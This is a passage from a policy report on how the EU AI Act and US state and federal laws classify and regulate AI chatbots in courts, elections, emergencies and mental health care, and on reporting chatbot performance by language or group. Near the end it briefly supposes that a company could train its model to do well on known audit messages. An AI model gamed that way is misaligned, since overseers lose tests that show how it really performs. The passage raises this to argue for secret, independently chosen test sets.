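| Courts | Drafting a judgment; choosing precedents to fit the facts of a case | Transcribing a hearing; keyword search; a court website's chatbot that explains deadlines |
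| Legal help | – | Tools for litigants and their lawyers |
| Elections | Matching a voter's views to a party; a chatbot that campaigns for a candidate | Neutral information about when, where and how to vote |
| Emergencies | Ranking calls by urgency; triaging emergency patients | Transcribing calls; booking medical appointments |

The European Commission accepts that errors in a court transcript may affect fundamental rights, but it classifies transcription as a technical task because the software does not analyze the evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the risk that the software gets a witness's dialect wrong. The classification could change if the software also summarizes the key arguments for the judge.

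A high-risk system stays in that category even if a human makes the final decision, but systems for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks are exempt. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists examples of exempt systems, including one that translates applications for public benefits and one that summarizes medical reports for an official who must also read them. Models can lose detail in summaries, as the street vendor experiment showed, so the exemption for summaries depends heavily on officials reading the originals.

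General chatbots are harder to classify because classification under the Act depends on what the provider intends the system for. A company cannot escape the high-risk rules just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended if the company's advertising or examples promote them, or if the company presents the system as suitable for almost anything without consistently ruling them out.

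Point 8(a) fairly clearly does not apply to a litigant who asks a chatbot how to contest an eviction, however badly the chatbot answers, because the litigant is not a judicial authority. But a court that sets up a general chatbot to draft judgments could take on the provider's duties itself.

The high-risk rules also don't cover chatbots that answer voters' questions about registration or polling places, so they would not require the provider of a chatbot in Europe to measure or fix a gap like the 16-point one between English and Spanish. The rules are less clear on voting advice. A dedicated AI system that recommends parties is high-risk, while a general chatbot with sufficient safeguards, such as clearly refusing to give voting advice, is not. The Dutch test suggests that developers' safeguards were insufficient, but the guidelines also exclude systems that influence votes unintentionally,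 so whether those chatbots are high-risk is open to argument.

If a suicidal person writes to a chatbot, whether the Act classes that chatbot as high-risk depends on whom the person thinks they are contacting. A chatbot that sorts messages to an emergency mental health service by urgency is high-risk. A general or companion chatbot probably is not, even if the person tells no one else, because someone who writes to it is not contacting such a service. A tool like ChatGPT Health is a borderline case. Advising users how urgently to see a clinician is close to triage, but the Act refers to emergency patient triage, and most of the Commission's examples are systems that emergency services or hospitals use.

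Some rules still apply to systems outside the high-risk category. Since August 2026, for example, chatbots have generally had to make clear to users that they are talking to an AI, but this disclosure does not make the answers equally good.

### When the EU rules apply

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Shortly before then, the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2, 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). A triage tool that counts as a medical device may therefore get the later date. The amending law also lets the Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements for such products where existing product law protects people at least as well, according to the Future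 of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards for complying with them were not ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The Commission's guidelines are also unfinished, though the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the final version is due by the end of the year.

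When the rules take effect in December 2027, the Act will generally exempt systems already on the market unless their design later changes significantly. The draft guidelines give August 2030 as the deadline for older systems intended for public authorities. A court could therefore use an untested system for years after the rules take effect.

### US laws on AI therapy and companion chatbots

In 2025, Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed laws regulating AI that offers mental health care, and New York and California passed laws requiring companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicide risk.

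| State | Main requirements | Enforcement | Equal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy, and AI may not conduct it | State licensing department; up to $10,000 per violation | Not required |
| Nevada | Companies may not offer or advertise AI as providing professional mental health care | State; up to $15,000 per violation | Not required |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies face limits on advertising and on selling users' data | State consumer protection division; up to $2,500 per violation | Only in an optional safety policy |
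| New York | Companion chatbots must detect suicidal statements, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are not human | State attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | Not required |
| California | Companion chatbots must have a published suicide protocol and extra protections for minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Not required |

Illinois still lets therapists use AI for paperwork and, with the client's consent, for notes on recorded sessions. Therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate with clients as a therapist would, or detect clients' emotions. The law exempts peer support, religious counseling and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A general chatbot that nobody markets as a therapist is therefore probably still legal, although many people use it as one. As in the EU, a lot depends on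 how the company describes its product.

Utah is more permissive. A company can gain some legal protection against claims that its chatbot practices therapy without a license if it files a safety policy and follows it. The policy must describe tests showing that the chatbot poses no greater risk to users than therapy with a licensed professional, and it must include measures to prevent discriminatory treatment of users. Utah's law comes closest of the five to requiring equal performance, but filing a policy is optional, and the law does not specify which groups to compare or how.

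The New York and California laws address a serious weakness in companion chatbots, which rarely referred users with suicidal thoughts to crisis help in Liao and colleagues' simulated conversations. Some general chatbots may also count as companions under these laws if they remember users and sustain a relationship with them.

A company could comply with either law and still serve some users badly, because neither sets a minimum detection rate or requires tests in languages other than English. Someone who writes only that nothing will ever get better may not trigger the protocol, since models respond much less reliably to hopelessness than to explicit talk of suicide. If a chatbot recognizes explicit statements in English but misses them in Haitian Creole, the misses would barely lower the average detection rate across all users, because so few of them write in Haitian Creole.

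From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made and what protocols they use. The number of referrals alone is not very informative, because a rise could mean that the chatbot got better at detecting distress, that more distressed people used it, or that it started referring people who did not need help. The law does not require companies to break the number down by group.

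### Federal rules on health care

The main US federal protection against unequal care is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools", including AI. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The health department's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule.

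The duty to identify such tools fits older risk calculators better than language models. A calculator may have a box for race, which a hospital can find and question. Even without such a box, a language model's output may change because a doctor's note mentions the patient's race. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but a hospital might not notice the problem unless it ran an audit, which the rule does not explicitly require.

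The rule also requires a provider that uses machine translation for a text critical to a patient's rights or care to have a qualified human translator check it. But the rule does not protect someone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain, because no covered provider is using the tool.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the rule that treated gender identity discrimination as a form of sex discrimination. The court left the section on decision tools in place but weakened protection for transgender patients, one of the groups for whom models gave different recommendations in the emergency department studies.

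The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat a disease, but generally not products sold for general wellness. When its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, the FDA had not authorized any. The advisers considered what evidence companies should provide for devices such as a chatbot that treats depression. The exclusion of wellness products leaves a gap similar to the one in Illinois. A company that claims its chatbot treats depression needs evidence, while one that offers a friendly chatbot for stress may need none, even if depressed people use both.

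### Restriction or access

Supporters of restriction argue that people with the fewest alternatives should not have to settle for unsafe help. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois department that enforces the state's law, defended it by saying that people deserve care from qualified professionals. People who cannot afford a therapist may also be less able to get a second opinion, or to sue if a chatbot's advice harms them. If a cheap chatbot counts as care, governments and insurers have less reason to pay for therapists.

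Opponents reply that a ban does not provide anyone with a therapist. Slingshot AI, which makes the therapy app Ash, blocked users in Illinois and told them that the law banned apps like Ash but left general chatbots free to cause harm. The company has a commercial interest, but it is right that the law leaves the most widely used chatbots available. Illinois residents are not necessarily worse off, since ChatGPT and Gemini did better than Ash in Robert Hart's small test of crisis lines.

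Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association sees a possible role for chatbots that are based on research and tested with experts, given the shortage of therapists, but does not think the products on the market meet that standard. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) also see possible benefits, and warn that a chatbot may cause harm by ending a conversation with someone in crisis. Their primer came from a workshop by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies, and takes no position on the state bans.

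Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a chatbot with. Suppose that half of the people who see a therapist get better, as do a fifth of those who use a chatbot and a tenth of those who get no help. In a group of 100 people where 80 would otherwise see a therapist and 20 would get no help, 42 would get better without the chatbot, but only 20 would if everyone used it. In a second group of 100 where only 10 would otherwise see a therapist, 14 would get better without the chatbot and 20 with it. Banning the chatbot would therefore help the first group and harm the second.

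These numbers are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real ones. The trials of Tessa and of Heinz and colleagues' chatbot compared users with people on a waitlist, so they cannot show whether either chatbot is as good as a therapist. Their results do not apply to untested products. The calculation also treats all outcomes as equal, although one death could outweigh many small improvements.

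The right comparison for a chatbot depends on the user's situation and what the company claims. A chatbot should be compared with a therapist if the user would otherwise see one or the company claims to replace one. For someone who is lonely and has nobody to talk to, a friend or no help is a more realistic comparison. In an acute crisis in the United States, "no help" is usually the wrong comparison because anyone with a phone can call 988 for free. The chatbot should instead be compared with a person who can connect the user to a counselor. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a similar role for "gatekeepers", ordinary people trained to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and refer them to it.

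Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary hospital stay, and that emergency intervention can be especially fraught for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. A chatbot that gives these people a helpline number and then ends the conversation may not help them at all. New York and California require chatbots to make a referral, but not to keep talking or suggest another source of support, such as a trusted friend.

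There is a strong case for banning products that pose as therapists, because they invite people to trust them as they would a clinician, usually without comparable evidence. The case for preventing chatbots from discussing distress at all is much weaker. Such a rule would be hardest on people who have nobody else to tell, and there is no good evidence that it would make them safer.

### What a duty to report by group would involve

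A legal duty to report results by group would require decisions about at least four things:

1. The measure has to reflect what users need. For a suicidal message, this could be the share of replies that recognize the risk and name a crisis service the user can reach.
2. The law has to name the groups. Language is the easiest place to start, because a company can test it without knowing anything sensitive about its users.
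3. The test has to be large enough. Detecting a fall from 70% to 65% in good replies takes about 1,400 independent replies per group for an 80% chance of success. For the EU's 24 official languages, that is about 34,000 replies, far fewer than the 250,000 that Goel and colleagues collected.
4. Someone other than the company should choose some of the test messages and keep them secret, or the company could train its model to do well on them.

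Counterfactual audits can supply much of this evidence without data on real users, but they cannot show who was actually harmed. To study real users, companies need sensitive information, such as ethnicity or health. The amended AI Act lets them use it to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, even in systems that are not high-risk. But this permission does not oblige them to look for bias in those systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text.

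The European Commission's *Article 13* comes closest to requiring providers to report performance by group. It requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include, "when appropriate", the system's performance for the specific groups it is intended for. The provider gives these instructions to the organization using the system, such as a court or hospital, so a defendant or patient may never see them. The words "when appropriate" could also allow a provider to report only an average.

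Two US rules offer partial models for regulating unequal performance, but neither covers a chatbot that someone consults about suicide, eviction or voting. A 2024 federal rule requires makers of certified health record software to tell hospitals how they tested the fairness of predictive tools they supply, though in December 2025 the health department proposed dropping the requirement. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish yearly audits with results by sex and by race or ethnicity.

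California could adapt its annual report fairly easily by requiring results for each language. But the report would miss differences in detection if it counted only conversations in which a chatbot detected a crisis. Suppose 100 people write about suicide in English and 100 in Spanish, and a chatbot detects 90 of the English cases and 50 of the Spanish ones. If it refers everyone it detects, the company could report a referral rate of 100% in both languages, although 10 English speakers and 50 Spanish speakers got no referral. To reveal the gap, the state would have to require tests with messages that clinicians had already identified as suicidal.
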